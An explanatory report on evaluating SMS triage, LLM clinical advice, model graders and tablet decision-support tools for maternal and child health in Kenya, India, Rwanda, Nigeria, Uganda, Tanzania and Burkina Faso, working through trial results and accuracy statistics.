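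Some of the women who sent those 70 messages would write again in stronger terms or go to hospital anyway, and some would wait. Javan Waita, who directs Jacaranda's programmes in Kenya, told NPR that staff audit the quality of the answers. They can find missed emergencies only if they include a large random sample of unflagged messages. They also have to read the woman's message as carefully as the reply, because an accurate paragraph about swollen feet is still the wrong reply to a woman with pre-eclampsia.

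Nurses cannot read every message. Reading 15,000 messages a day at 30 seconds each would take 125 hours, and 18 nurses on the shifts assumed above work about 103 hours a day in total.

Reading a message on its own may not be enough either. *Detecting Urgency in Multilingual Medical SMS in Kenya* (Ngao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses texts from a different Kenyan service, Mobile WACh, in which nurses answer mothers by hand. One woman's entire message, "yeah", was urgent because a nurse had just asked if she still had a headache. About 30% of the women's messages were shorter than ten characters.

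The researchers trained language models to pick out messages that needed a reply within two hours. Two nurses had judged 21.4% of the messages to be that urgent. The researchers decided that for nurses to safely skip some messages, a model would have to catch 95% of the urgent ones while ruling out at least 30% of all messages. Showing the model the nurse's previous message raised the share of urgent messages it caught from 34% to 38%, and extra training on messages paired this way raised it to 45%, the best result they achieved.

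Language models have improved much since 2022, but none can interpret "yeah" without the question it answers. Patel told Hamilton that Jacaranda was still working on linking a woman's second question to her previous one, which suggests that PROMPTS sorted each message in isolation at the time.

### What the PROMPTS trial measured

Vatsa and colleagues tested whether offering women PROMPTS changes what they know and do. Because women enrol in the service at clinics, the study randomized 40 health facilities in eight counties rather than individual women. The researchers recruited 6,139 pregnant women in late 2021 and interviewed them by phone late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after birth. About 85% of women at PROMPTS facilities said they had received pregnancy advice by text, compared with 9% at the other facilities.

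The researchers combined the answers into six indices and expressed the differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much scores typically vary between women. The examples in the table are unadjusted percentages.

| Index | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Example, without and with PROMPTS |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 SD (0.03 to 0.12) | Questions on danger signs in pregnancy answered correctly: 67%, 71% |
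| Preparing for birth | 0.08 SD (0.02 to 0.13) | Reached the facility less than two hours before the birth: 25%, 22% |
| Routine care | 0.07 SD (0.03 to 0.11) | Had the recommended number of postnatal visits: 41%, 48% |
| Newborn care | 0.09 SD (0.07 to 0.12) | Often sang or talked to the baby: 82%, 88% |
| Content of postnatal care | 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.12) | A provider examined the mother: 54%, 61% |
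| Seeking care for danger signs | 0.04 SD (−0.01 to 0.08) | Sought care for a danger sign in herself after birth: 14%, 16% |

An effect of 0.08 SD is small, and would move a woman from the middle of the range past about 3% of the others. At Jacaranda's estimated cost of 74 cents per woman, small effects may still be worth having.

The index in the last row is the closest the trial came to measuring triage, and it is the only one without a statistically significant gain. One of its three parts did improve, with 2.1 percentage points more women seeking care for danger signs in themselves after the birth. The other two parts, seeking care for danger signs in pregnancy and in newborns, showed no clear change.

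This is weak evidence against the triage software, because the measure counts a woman who had no danger sign the same as one who bled and stayed at home, since neither sought care. The trial also tested the whole service, including the 10 to 40 informational texts women received each month during pregnancy, so the sorting of messages may have contributed nothing to the gains in the other rows. To evaluate the sorting, researchers would have to compare it with another way of handling the same messages, such as having nurses read them all.

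The trial could not show whether PROMPTS prevents deaths or serious illness. All of its outcomes came from what women reported by phone, so any who had died were missing from the results. Interviewers failed to reach about 10% of women after birth.

The trial was also far too small to reliably detect a 20% fall in maternal deaths. *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool* (Ochieng’, Hariharan and colleagues, 2024) gives a national rate of 362 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, which would mean about 22 deaths among the trial's 6,139 women. By the approximation that gave 81,000 patients for Penda, a trial would need about 195,000 women for an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, before allowing for similarities between women at the same facility. PROMPTS has an estimated 700,000 users a year, so a trial of that size is conceivable, though few funders would pay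 to follow up so many women.

Ochieng' and colleagues themselves studied PROMPTS in two of Nairobi's informal settlements, with a weaker design. Much of their evidence comes from comparing women who enrolled with women who did not, and the two groups may have differed from the start. They report in their abstract that enrolled women were 2.28 times more likely to have made four or more antenatal visits, but in the paper's results 2.28 is the odds ratio for having had any antenatal care. Four or more visits were made by 76% of enrolled women and 69% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

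### When nurses read every message

In the Mobile WACh NEO trial, which ran in Kenya from 2020 to 2023, nurses read all the messages that women sent. The researchers assigned 2,505 women to receive automated texts and exchange messages with a nurse, and compared them with women who received no messages. *Associations between text communication engagement and maternal-neonatal outcomes* (Peng, Wetzler and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve nurses, typically two at each of six sites, answered during business hours. Senior nurses, an obstetrician and a newborn specialist reviewed messages every week.

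PROMPTS could not give its messages this much expert attention. Ngao and colleagues counted 65,572 messages from women in the Mobile WACh NEO pilot and the first 20 months of the trial. PROMPTS receives that many in less than five days.

Even so, the service did not reduce newborn deaths. It did lead more women to seek clinical care, according to Global WACh's *Mobile WACh NEO trial results on the impact of interactive text communication* (2025). Peng and colleagues are more negative, writing that the main analysis found no significant differences in outcomes. Earlier studies of the platform reported gains in breastfeeding and contraception after birth.

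Prompt and competent answers do not necessarily save newborns. A mother may get the right advice but lack the bus fare, or reach a hospital that cannot treat her baby. Working hours may also have mattered. In the messaging group, 72% of infant deaths came in the first week of life, when a worried mother's text sent on a Friday night cannot safely wait until Monday. PROMPTS has an advantage here, since software can sort messages overnight and a nurse is on duty to receive the urgent ones. But the trial does not show that software sorts messages as well as nurses do, because it did not compare the two.

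Researchers are now testing a cheaper version in which community health workers, rather than nurses, answer the mothers. *Digital communication between mothers and community health workers to support neonatal health* is the protocol for this trial of 7,200 pregnant women at 20 sites in western Kenya. Community health workers are easier to find than nurses but have less training in recognising dangerous messages.

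### The same words in different letters

A sorting program can also work well on average but badly for women who write in a particular way. Many Indians type their languages in Roman letters, the alphabet of English, instead of their own scripts. There is no standard spelling, so the same word is spelled many ways. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects triage. LLMs labeled about 3,150 real WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal-health nonprofit, in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, as emergencies, non-emergencies or too vague to tell. In the nonprofit's data, women used Roman letters for 83% of Hindi messages and 73% of Telugu ones.

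The main measure was the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged messages that are truly urgent:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the invented clinic with 1,000 messages, 16 of the 66 flagged messages were urgent, so precision was 24%. Recall was 80%, and F1 was 37%. The researchers had three labels, so they calculated F1 for each and averaged the results, giving more weight to more common labels.

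In the first version of the study, scores were 5 to 12 points lower for messages in Roman letters. The gap varied a good deal between languages, as the scores of two of the models show.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5: own script | Claude Sonnet 4.5: Roman | GPT-4o: own script | GPT-4o: Roman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| Punjabi | 81.2 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
| Nepali | 83.1 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 62.1 |
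| Telugu | 82.9 | 71.5 | 81.4 | 67.6 |
| Marathi | 78.6 | 61.4 | 79.4 | 63.3 |
| Kannada | 83.7 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 68.7 |

Often the model had apparently interpreted the message correctly. One woman asked, in Hindi written in Roman letters, what she should and should not do in the eighth month. GPT-4o's explanation correctly described this as a general inquiry with no symptoms, but the model labelled it too vague to judge. When someone asked much the same question in Marathi script, the model labelled it a non-emergency.

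The first version had a serious weakness because its "correct" labels came from a panel of AI models. When the researchers checked the panel against 300 messages that people had labelled, it had caught only 86.8% of the emergencies. If the panel and the model under test both missed an emergency, the model was marked correct.

For a revised version in March 2026, people labelled all 3,153 messages. The gap between scripts remained and reached 24 points for one model in Nepali. The first version had put missed emergencies at between 5% and 8%, but against the human labels, the four best models failed to flag about a third of emergencies, whichever script the woman used. Although the two versions may not count misses in the same way, a difference this large is a good reason not to let AI models mark each other's work without human checks.

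In the revised figures, the models flagged nearly the same share of emergencies in Indian scripts (66.8%) and in Roman letters (65.4%). The larger difference was in the "too vague" label, which they gave to 25.2% of non-emergencies in Roman letters and 12.8% in Indian scripts. They also gave it to more of the Roman-letter emergencies (19.4% against 11.9%), and called fewer of them routine. Women who type in Roman letters mostly lose time if a service responds to messages labelled too vague by asking another question, but some of them will be in danger if it treats those messages as routine.

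Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the nonprofit. They multiply the 41 million people the organisation has reached since 2014 by the share of messages in Roman letters (56%) and the average loss in F1 (8.5 points). The estimate is unreliable because many of those people may never have sent a message, and a loss of 8.5 points in F1 does not mean 8.5% more errors.

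The gap seems real. The researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 test prompts into both scripts, keeping the medical content identical, and scores were still 5.4 points lower on average in Roman letters. Converting messages into the language's own script can partly close the gap. When GPT-4o did this first with the real Roman-letter messages, its score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and that of the open-weight model Qwen3 rose from 70.5 to 78.0. Translating into English helped somewhat less. Developers have since replaced the models in the study with better ones, which may have narrowed the gap, but a service would have to test its own model on its own users' spelling to know.

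### Rules that clinicians can read

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in daily use and the failings of the one it replaced. Nurses at Noora Health, a nonprofit, answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. Because they answer routine questions as well as urgent ones, they can mark any emergency they spot that the software missed.

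In the old system, an LLM read each message alongside a list of danger signs and decided whether it was an emergency. The team had tuned it to miss as few emergencies as possible, and in daily use its problem appeared to be too many false alarms. Two clinicians then independently labelled 769 messages, and the team kept 427 of them for the final test. The old system had caught only 56.5% of the emergencies in that set, missing 64 of 147. The set had a high proportion of emergencies and may have been harder than ordinary traffic.

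The replacement system uses an LLM to identify the symptom and a fixed rule to decide whether it is an emergency. If a woman writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha", Hindi for "the baby is not moving", one LLM step translates the message into English and another matches it to "reduced fetal movement", one of 184 symptoms on a list that clinicians drew up. The rule then takes account of her stage of pregnancy. It treats reduced movement as an emergency in the second and third trimesters, but not in the first, when she could not expect to feel the baby move. The new system caught 81% of the emergencies in the test (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%) and missed 28.

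Most of the improvement came from the clinicians writing down rules they had previously kept in their heads. When the team gave the rules to the LLM and let it decide, the LLM caught 83.7%, about as many. But the split lets staff trace a mistake to a bad translation, an overlooked symptom, a wrong stage of pregnancy or a missing rule. Clinicians have added 48 rules since launch without changing the LLM's instructions. This is an efficient use of scarce experts, because a rule that takes an hour to write applies to every later message, although any error in the rule does too.

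*MATRI (2026)*, which describes another Indian chatbot, reports a higher recall of 88.5%, with 90.9% precision. Its test used 150 expert-curated items in three language-specific sets, so the two recall figures are hard to compare.

Noora's new system has sorted 152,421 messages since launch and flagged 18.7% of them. Jagga and colleagues report an over-escalation rate of 17.8% and no increase in missed emergencies. Both findings rest on corrections by nurses, who see the software's label as they work. The researchers acknowledge that nurses make mistakes under time pressure. In the test, the recall and F1 imply that about 38% of the flags were wrong by the clinicians' judgment. If the 17.8% is also a share of flags, the nurses are probably leaving many false alarms uncorrected, and they may be failing to correct missed emergencies as well.

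The clinicians' labels are better evidence, but they cover only 769 messages, less than half a day's traffic. The two clinicians agreed on only 83% of them, and the senior clinician's label was used for the rest. Checking that the system works equally well in every language would take many more labels, since only 22 of the messages are in Odia. But the clinicians do the labelling on top of their clinical duties, and Noora's agreements with the government forbid it to send patient data to commercial labelling firms.

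## Community health workers in Rwanda: using experts before deployment

Noora's clinicians label messages from a service that women already use. Experts can also check a system before any patient depends on it, by judging its answers to test questions. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues tried this in Rwanda for community health workers, local people with short training who give basic care and refer patients they cannot treat. Rwanda has about 60,000 of these workers and no advice line where they can ask a clinician about a difficult case.

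### Questions from four districts

The researchers recruited 101 workers and trained them for a day to describe a case in a fixed order: the patient's symptoms, the background, the worker's assessment, the action taken and a question for a clinician. Over three weeks, the workers recorded 7,143 cases in Kinyarwanda on their phones. Six nurses listened to the recordings and rejected 1,534 that were incomplete, inaudible or out of order. Software translated the remaining 5,609 into English, and linguists corrected the translations.

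Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then answered 5,422 of the questions, and so did five LLMs. Six senior doctors graded the answers to a random sample of 524 questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. For each question, two of them independently scored the clinician's answer and the models' answers from 1 to 5 on 11 scales. Some concerned medical quality, such as agreement with accepted practice and the omission of important information. Others covered the severity and likelihood of harm, clarity, fit with conditions in Rwanda and demographic bias. When two scores differed by more than a point, the doctors discussed them, and the researchers dropped 18 questions on which the doctors could not agree.

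| Who answered | Mean score, English questions |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2 Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |
| General practitioners | about 3.7 |

In Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored 0.15 points lower on average but still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron, produced nothing usable, although its developers had trained it specifically on medical texts.

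The clinicians' answers were short. General practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including what mattered. The graders seem to have liked the models' long, structured replies, but a health worker treating a feverish child might prefer a short one. Graders needed only three years' experience, and the general practitioners had between two and five, so some graders may have known no more than the doctors they were marking.

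A mean score of 4.5 does not show how often an answer was dangerous. At Penda, the physicians in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* judged that the program's guidance followed local guidelines in 99% of records, but they found harmful advice in 7.8%. The Rwandan sample was also too small to rule out rare dangerous answers. Even if the doctors had found no dangerous answer to any of the 506 remaining questions, the true rate could have been as high as 0.6%. At that rate, if every worker in the country asked one question a day, about 350 answers a day would be dangerous. Rare subjects had even less coverage. Only 56 of the 5,609 questions concerned epidemics, so a random sample of 506 would contain about five.

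### What a programme can use again

A general practitioner's answer cost $5.43 and a nurse's $3.80. A model's answer cost about a third of a cent in English and slightly more in Kinyarwanda, because models split Kinyarwanda into more of the small units of text that developers charge for. The senior doctors who assessed the answers received $9.17 per assessment, about 2,600 times the cost of a model's English answer. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that even at a tenth of that fee, checking one question per community health worker per working day would cost Rwanda over $13 million a year.

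With a test set, experts do much of the work only once. At the fees the paper gives, screening and translating the questions cost roughly $10,000, excluding phones, training and software. All five models in the study already have successors, and the health ministry could use the same questions to test these or any other model a company offered. It could also repeat the test whenever a company changed its model.

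However, the doctors' grades apply only to the old model's answers. Having two doctors grade a new model's answers to 524 questions could cost another $9,600. That is affordable once, but less so if the developer updates its model every few months.

The test can also become less reliable over time. The researchers published the 524 sampled questions with their answers, so developers may train future models on them, deliberately or not, and scores would then rise without the advice getting better. The Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the ministry's implementing agency, holds the full set and gives access only on request, so it could draw new questions from the remaining 5,000 or so.

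### Scores from Kenya and Nigeria

A test in Kenya gave a result similar to Rwanda's. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, physicians graded answers to 507 vignettes, or short case descriptions, without knowing who had written them. Clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 for agreement with guidelines, and the five models scored between 4.25 and 4.72. Clinicians averaged 3.16 for the extent of possible harm, where a high score means little harm, and the models scored between 4.29 and 4.68. The differences among the models were mostly too small to be sure of, so a ministry could have used this test to rule out a bad model but would have struggled to choose between two good ones.

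Models differed far more on *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026), a Nigerian test of fever triage. A program generated its 200 cases to resemble 1,200 real visits to health centres in Oyo State. In each case, the model must choose between referring the patient within the hour, referring the same day and treating on the spot. Only one choice is correct, so a computer can mark the test at almost no cost.

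| Model | Correct choices | "Safety score" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.0% | 100% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.5% | 100% |

The safety score is the share of the 100 most urgent cases that the model did not choose to treat on the spot. The last two models almost never gave an answer readable by the marking program, which counted unreadable answers as safe. The researchers limited replies to about 100 words, which may have cut these models off before they reached a decision. The score also doesn't penalize a model for postponing a meningitis patient's referral from within the hour to later the same day. A program that answered "refer now" every time would get 100% for safety and 50% for correct choices, beating two of the Llama models.

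Gabriel and colleagues did not test the claim in their abstract that systems with built-in World Health Organization guidelines outperform general models by up to 28.5 percentage points. All six models received the same instructions, which named the guidelines without including their text, and 28.5 points is the gap between Claude Sonnet and the smallest Llama. To measure what guidelines add, researchers would have to give the same model the same cases with and without them. Noora's test came closer to this comparison, and its LLM caught many more emergencies once it had the clinicians' written rules.

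A single author decided the correct answers, and no panel of physicians checked them. That author also founded the company behind Iyawo, a clinical advice program that runs on Claude Sonnet, the model that came first in the test. The test is easy to rerun, but its results are reliable only if the author's answers are correct.

### Having a model do the grading

For open questions like the Rwandan ones, the cheap alternative to paying doctors again is to have an LLM grade the answers. This works best with written criteria. Suppose a worker asks about a two-year-old with fever, a positive malaria test and a convulsion that morning. A doctor might write three criteria:

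- The answer tells the worker to refer the child immediately (5 points).
- It gives the correct treatment to start before the journey (3 points).
- It suggests caring for the child at home (minus 5 points).

The grading model receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and checks whether the answer meets each criterion. Software then adds up the points. An answer that named the right medicine but advised staying at home would score minus 2 out of a possible 8. If a doctor needed 15 minutes to write the criteria for each question, 500 questions would take 125 hours, and the programme could apply the same criteria to every later model.

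The Rwandan scales are more general, so the grader has to know what was important to decide whether an answer omits "important information". *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examines where model graders and clinicians disagree about the completeness of medical chatbots' answers. It cites a finding from outside medicine that criteria specific to each question work better than coarse ones. Unreliable grading of completeness is a problem because most of the major safety concerns at Penda were omissions.

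Model graders agree with physicians fairly well on average. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, finds moderate to strong agreement in many settings, depending on the task, the criteria and the model. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports ranges from 49 studies, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement: 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Answering a health worker's question is closer to complex reasoning.

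Physicians agree with each other not much better than a model grader agrees with them. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, the F1 score for agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between the model grader and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians. In MedHELM, another test, a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43). So a model can probably replace one additional doctor's opinion of an ordinary answer.

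A model grader can agree with physicians on most answers and still miss the rare dangerous ones, just as a triage system can be accurate overall and still miss emergencies. A programme considering a model grader should check what share of the harmful answers it caught, using a list that only physicians can supply.

There is much less evidence on grading in African and South Asian languages, and little of it concerns medicine. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers as graders of language lessons in ten African languages, using 100 samples. The native speakers mostly gave higher marks, especially for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy, and their marks differed from the model's more in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic or Somali. A grader that is too harsh about language would mainly waste experts' time. The panel of models that missed 13% of emergencies in Indian women's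 messages made a more dangerous mistake. Neither result is a good guide to how a model would grade medical advice in Kinyarwanda, so Rwandan doctors would need to grade a sample alongside it.

### When the grader has the same blind spot

A model that has not learned that a drug is unsafe in early pregnancy may recommend it. If the grader is the same model, or one trained on much the same texts, it will probably approve the answer. Li and colleagues consider such shared errors the most likely to harm patients, because the grader cannot detect them. In 27 of their 49 studies, the only graders came from OpenAI's GPT family, and 13 studies involved no human experts.

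This is easy to miss, as an example with invented numbers shows. A system gives 1,000 answers, of which 80 are harmful. The grader normally catches 80% of the harmful answers and flags none of the other 920. In the second row, half of the harmful answers come from gaps in knowledge that the grader shares with the system, and the grader catches only 10% of those.

| | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers approved | Overall agreement with physicians |
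|---|---|---|---|
| No shared gaps | 64 | 16 | 98.4% |
| Half the errors from shared gaps | 36 | 44 | 95.6% |

The number of harmful answers that get through nearly triples, while overall agreement falls by less than three points. The programme's grader may agree almost perfectly with a second model that has the same gaps, if that is the only comparison the programme makes.

A grading model from another company helps if its gaps in medical knowledge differ from those of the model it checks. They may well differ for common diseases, but every large model has presumably been trained on far more text about American hospitals than about what a Rwandan community health worker may prescribe. Criteria written by doctors are a better remedy because they can name an unsafe drug, so the grader only has to check whether the answer recommends it. But the criteria cover only the mistakes the doctors thought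 of, so someone qualified still has to read a random sample of the answers the grader approved.

The grader may change as well. None of the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed tested whether a grader's marks stay stable over time. If a programme replaces its grader along with its advice model, it cannot tell whether a higher score comes from better advice or more lenient grading.

### Agreement with village health teams

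Agreement is an even weaker measure when the people an AI is compared with are not experts. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that an AI-assisted fever-tracking system piloted in four districts of Uganda closely matched the judgments of village health teams, the country's community health workers.

How accurate such a system is depends on how accurate the workers are and on which cases the two disagree about. Suppose the workers make a yes-or-no judgment and are right 80% of the time, and the AI agrees with them in 90% of cases. The AI is right 90% of the time if the workers are wrong in every case where the two disagree, but only 70% of the time if the workers are right in all of those cases. An AI that always agreed with the workers would make all the same mistakes, so it would be useless as a check on them, though it might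 still reduce their paperwork or count fevers faster.

To find out more, researchers need a better standard than the workers' own judgment. Humes, Griffith and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of recording of malaria rapid diagnostic test results*, compared results recorded by staff at 16 Ugandan health facilities with an outside panel's readings of the same tests. *Evaluating the performance of an artificial intelligence-based electronic reader* (2025) compared a trained panel's readings with those of HealthPulse, a phone app that reads malaria tests from photographs, in Uganda and three West African countries. The app agreed strongly with the panel overall but did much worse when the line on the test was faint. The nonprofit Medic (2025) has announced that it is building the app into software that guides community health workers in Uganda and Kenya.

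A child with malaria can go untreated even when the test strip is read correctly. The Communication Initiative summarises an older Ugandan study in which community health workers used these tests where malaria was common. Of the children they saw, 11% got no malaria drug although a microscope showed the parasite in their blood, often in numbers too low for the test to detect. The worker, the panel and the app could all have agreed that those tests were negative.

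### From the question to the patient

The Rwandan workers recorded their questions in a quiet place, after being trained and told to include the patient's age, sex and condition. The nurses still rejected 21% of the recordings. In daily use, workers who are tired or in a hurry would send a program questions like the rejected ones. Those recordings would make a good second test of whether a model asks for a missing age or guesses it. The study allowed each model only one reply, so it could not reward a model for asking.

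A follow-up study, PATH's *Assessing the Potential Utility of Large Language Models*, uses an LLM to analyse recordings of real conversations between workers and patients in Rwanda, which avoids much of the problem of test questions being tidier than real conversations. But the analysis takes place after the visit and does not affect care, so the study cannot show whether workers would follow the LLM's advice.

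Community health workers might follow AI advice too readily. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025), 36 health workers in Lagos answered 15 women's health questions with and without ChatGPT-3.5. Clinicians rated the answers written with ChatGPT higher. In a survey afterwards, doctors and nurses were more likely than community health workers to report disagreeing with ChatGPT. Each group had only 12 people, but the result is what we would expect if people with less training find it harder to spot mistakes in an answer.

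Patients may also not get better even when the health worker follows good advice. The best advice for a community health worker is often to send the child to a clinic, but in the older Ugandan study, families took fewer than 15% of the referred children to one, according to The Communication Initiative.

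## Earlier tablet tools for treating sick children, and why their use declined

Aid agencies and health ministries gave frontline workers digital advice long before language models existed. Their tablet programs follow fixed rules, mostly taken from the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), a protocol the World Health Organization and UNICEF developed in the 1990s for clinics with few or no doctors. The paper version of IMCI is a booklet of charts, and busy nurses skip much of it. In an early evaluation in Burkina Faso, nurses had checked only 28% of children for three basic danger signs (Blanchet, Sanon and colleagues, 2023, *Realistic Evaluation of the Integrated Electronic Diagnosis Approach (IeDA)*).

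Developers hoped that a program requiring an answer to each question would stop health workers from skipping any. The programs changed prescribing a great deal, but many health workers used them for only some children, or only after the consultation.

Use fell in some projects but not all. Burkina Faso's program spread to more than 67% of the country and about 200,000 consultations a month, according to *Predicting malaria epidemics in Burkina Faso with machine learning*. A project in three clinics in Afghanistan's Kabul province ended in December 2017 because of insecurity, according to *Can the use of digital algorithms improve quality care?* In other projects, the tablets stayed in the clinics but clinicians often worked without them. Those projects are the hardest to oversee because the data reaching headquarters can look fine.

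### From a cough to a prescription

Suppose a mother brings in an 18-month-old boy who has had a cough and fever for three days. The nurse opens a record on the tablet, and the program takes her through a fixed sequence.

1. **Danger signs.** Is the boy unable to drink, does he vomit everything, and has he had convulsions? One yes would mean sending him to hospital urgently. The mother answers no to all three.
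2. **Cough.** The nurse counts his breaths for a full minute and gets 46. She looks for the lower chest drawing in as he breathes and listens for stridor, a harsh noise. She finds neither.
3. **Fever.** His temperature is 38.7°C, his neck is not stiff and a rapid malaria test is negative.
4. **Classification and treatment.** For a child between one and five, IMCI treats 40 or more breaths a minute as fast. The program classifies the illness as pneumonia and displays a dose of the antibiotic amoxicillin, advice for the mother and a date for a return visit.

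If the nurse had entered 36 breaths, the program would have classified the illness as a cold and recommended no antibiotic. The prescription depends on this one number, and the program cannot check whether she counted the breaths.

Experts can check rules like these before anyone uses them to treat a child. *Impact of digital clinical decision support on quality of care* (Hürlimann, Landi and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for ALMANACH, an IMCI program, in Somalia. The developers drew the rules as a flowchart, and panels of clinicians from the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and elsewhere reviewed it. The team then ran test cases through the software in English, translated it into Somali and tested it again.

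### Fewer antibiotics and similar recovery

The largest trials tested ePOCT+, which goes beyond IMCI by covering children up to age 14 and adding measurements of oxygen and haemoglobin and a blood test for inflammation. In *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023) randomized 40 Tanzanian health facilities to use ePOCT+ or continue usual care, and included 44,306 consultations over 11 months. Clinicians using ePOCT+ prescribed antibiotics to 23.2% of children, compared with 70.1% under usual care.

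Withholding so many antibiotics could have harmed some children, so the researchers checked on them about a week later. They counted a case as a clinical failure if the child was neither cured nor improved, or had an unplanned hospital stay. This happened to 3.7% of children treated with the tool and 3.8% of those treated without it. After adjustment, the confidence interval ran from 15% fewer failures to 10% more, so even its upper end was well below the 30% increase that the researchers had set as their limit.

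*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-randomized study of 32 health centres in Rwanda. Half used ePOCT+ from the start, and the other half switched to it after five months. Antibiotic prescribing fell by almost the same amount as in Tanzania.

Both trials took their antibiotic figures from clinicians' own entries, and clinicians left many records unfinished. As a check, the researchers assumed that every child with an unfinished record had received an antibiotic. The Tanzanian figures in the last column come from applying that assumption to the trial's published counts.

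| | Children given antibiotics, finished records only | Counting every unfinished record as an antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, usual care | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| Tanzania, ePOCT+ | 23.2% | 42.0% |
| Rwanda, usual care | 70.5% | 80.0% |
| Rwanda, ePOCT+ | 24.5% | 43.3% |

The reduction is large either way. Kulinkina and colleagues think the truth in Rwanda is probably closer to the last column.

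The Rwandan trial is less reassuring about safety. Severe outcomes, mostly hospital admissions that no clinician had recommended, affected 0.66% of children in the first group of centres to use the tool and 0.36% in centres not yet using it. When the other centres switched to the tool, their rate rose from 0.36% to 0.58%. Kulinkina and colleagues count this as no difference, so they suspect that the first group of centres had sicker patients. But the adjusted ratio was 1.64, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 2.85, which is compatible with no change or with nearly three times as many severe outcomes. Tanzania's randomized trial is better evidence that the tool is safe. It found unrecommended admissions in 0.4% of children in both groups, although its confidence interval also allows an increase of up to 69%.

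In Burkina Faso, the Swiss charity Terre des hommes and the health ministry ran a program called IeDA. Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI*, evaluated how well nurses there followed the protocol. They planned a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which districts receive a program one after another in random order, so that researchers can compare districts that have it with those still waiting. Only four of the eight districts received IeDA during the trial because of problems with funding and logistics.

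One trained nurse observed each consultation, and a second examined the child again afterwards. Nurses with tablets completed 79% of the recommended steps, against 54% without. For the three danger signs, the figures were 95% and 34%. The consulting nurse's classification matched the second nurse's for 79% of children seen with a tablet and 73% of those seen without. About the same share of children received all the treatments their classification called for, 77% with tablets and 78% without. Nurses without tablets already treated malaria and pneumonia well, which left little room for improvement. Drugs were also scarcer in the tablet districts, where observers found amoxicillin in stock on 74% of visits, compared with 90% in the others. The tablets did seem to reduce unnecessary antibiotics, which 10% of children received when nurses used tablets and 23% when they didn't.

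The Somali evaluation of ALMANACH reported the largest changes, in one of the hardest settings. Somalia has about 0.11 health workers per 1,000 people, and the seven clinics were in the region most affected by the conflict. After ALMANACH was introduced, antibiotic prescribing fell from 58.1% to 16.0%, and the share of children whom nurses checked for danger signs rose from 1.3% to 99%. Hürlimann and colleagues had no comparison clinics, and the nurses took a refresher course on IMCI during the study. The nurses also knew they were being observed, which probably accounts for part of the 99%.

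All these programs included training and extra supervision, and ePOCT+ also included new diagnostic tests. The results come from the whole package, so a ministry that keeps only the tablets should expect smaller benefits.

### Children who never reach the tablet

In Tanzania, clinicians did not use ePOCT+ to manage 24% of the enrolled children. In Rwanda, clinicians left 30% of new cases unfinished on the tablets. That figure includes the months of usual care, when they used the same tablets only to record what they did. One reason was that some clinicians had to enter the same visit on the tablet, in a paper register and in an electronic medical record.

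The researchers knew about these children because assistants registered each one on the tablet before the clinician took over. Without such assistants, a child whom the nurse treats from memory does not appear in the tablet data. A monitor at headquarters would see fewer consultations, all complete, and could easily conclude that fewer children had come in that month.

The monitor needs a second count of patients to discover the gap. In Nigeria's Adamawa State, which was recovering from the Boko Haram insurgency, ALMANACH grew from 12 pilot clinics to nearly 400. The clinics also kept sending in their routine monthly reports, which provided a second count. *Digital innovations and health information systems* (Bernasconi, Ishaya and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources for children under five in the same clinics and quarters between 2017 and 2021. The tablets recorded 116,018 malaria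 cases and the routine reports 233,548, and the two counts diverged further as the project expanded.

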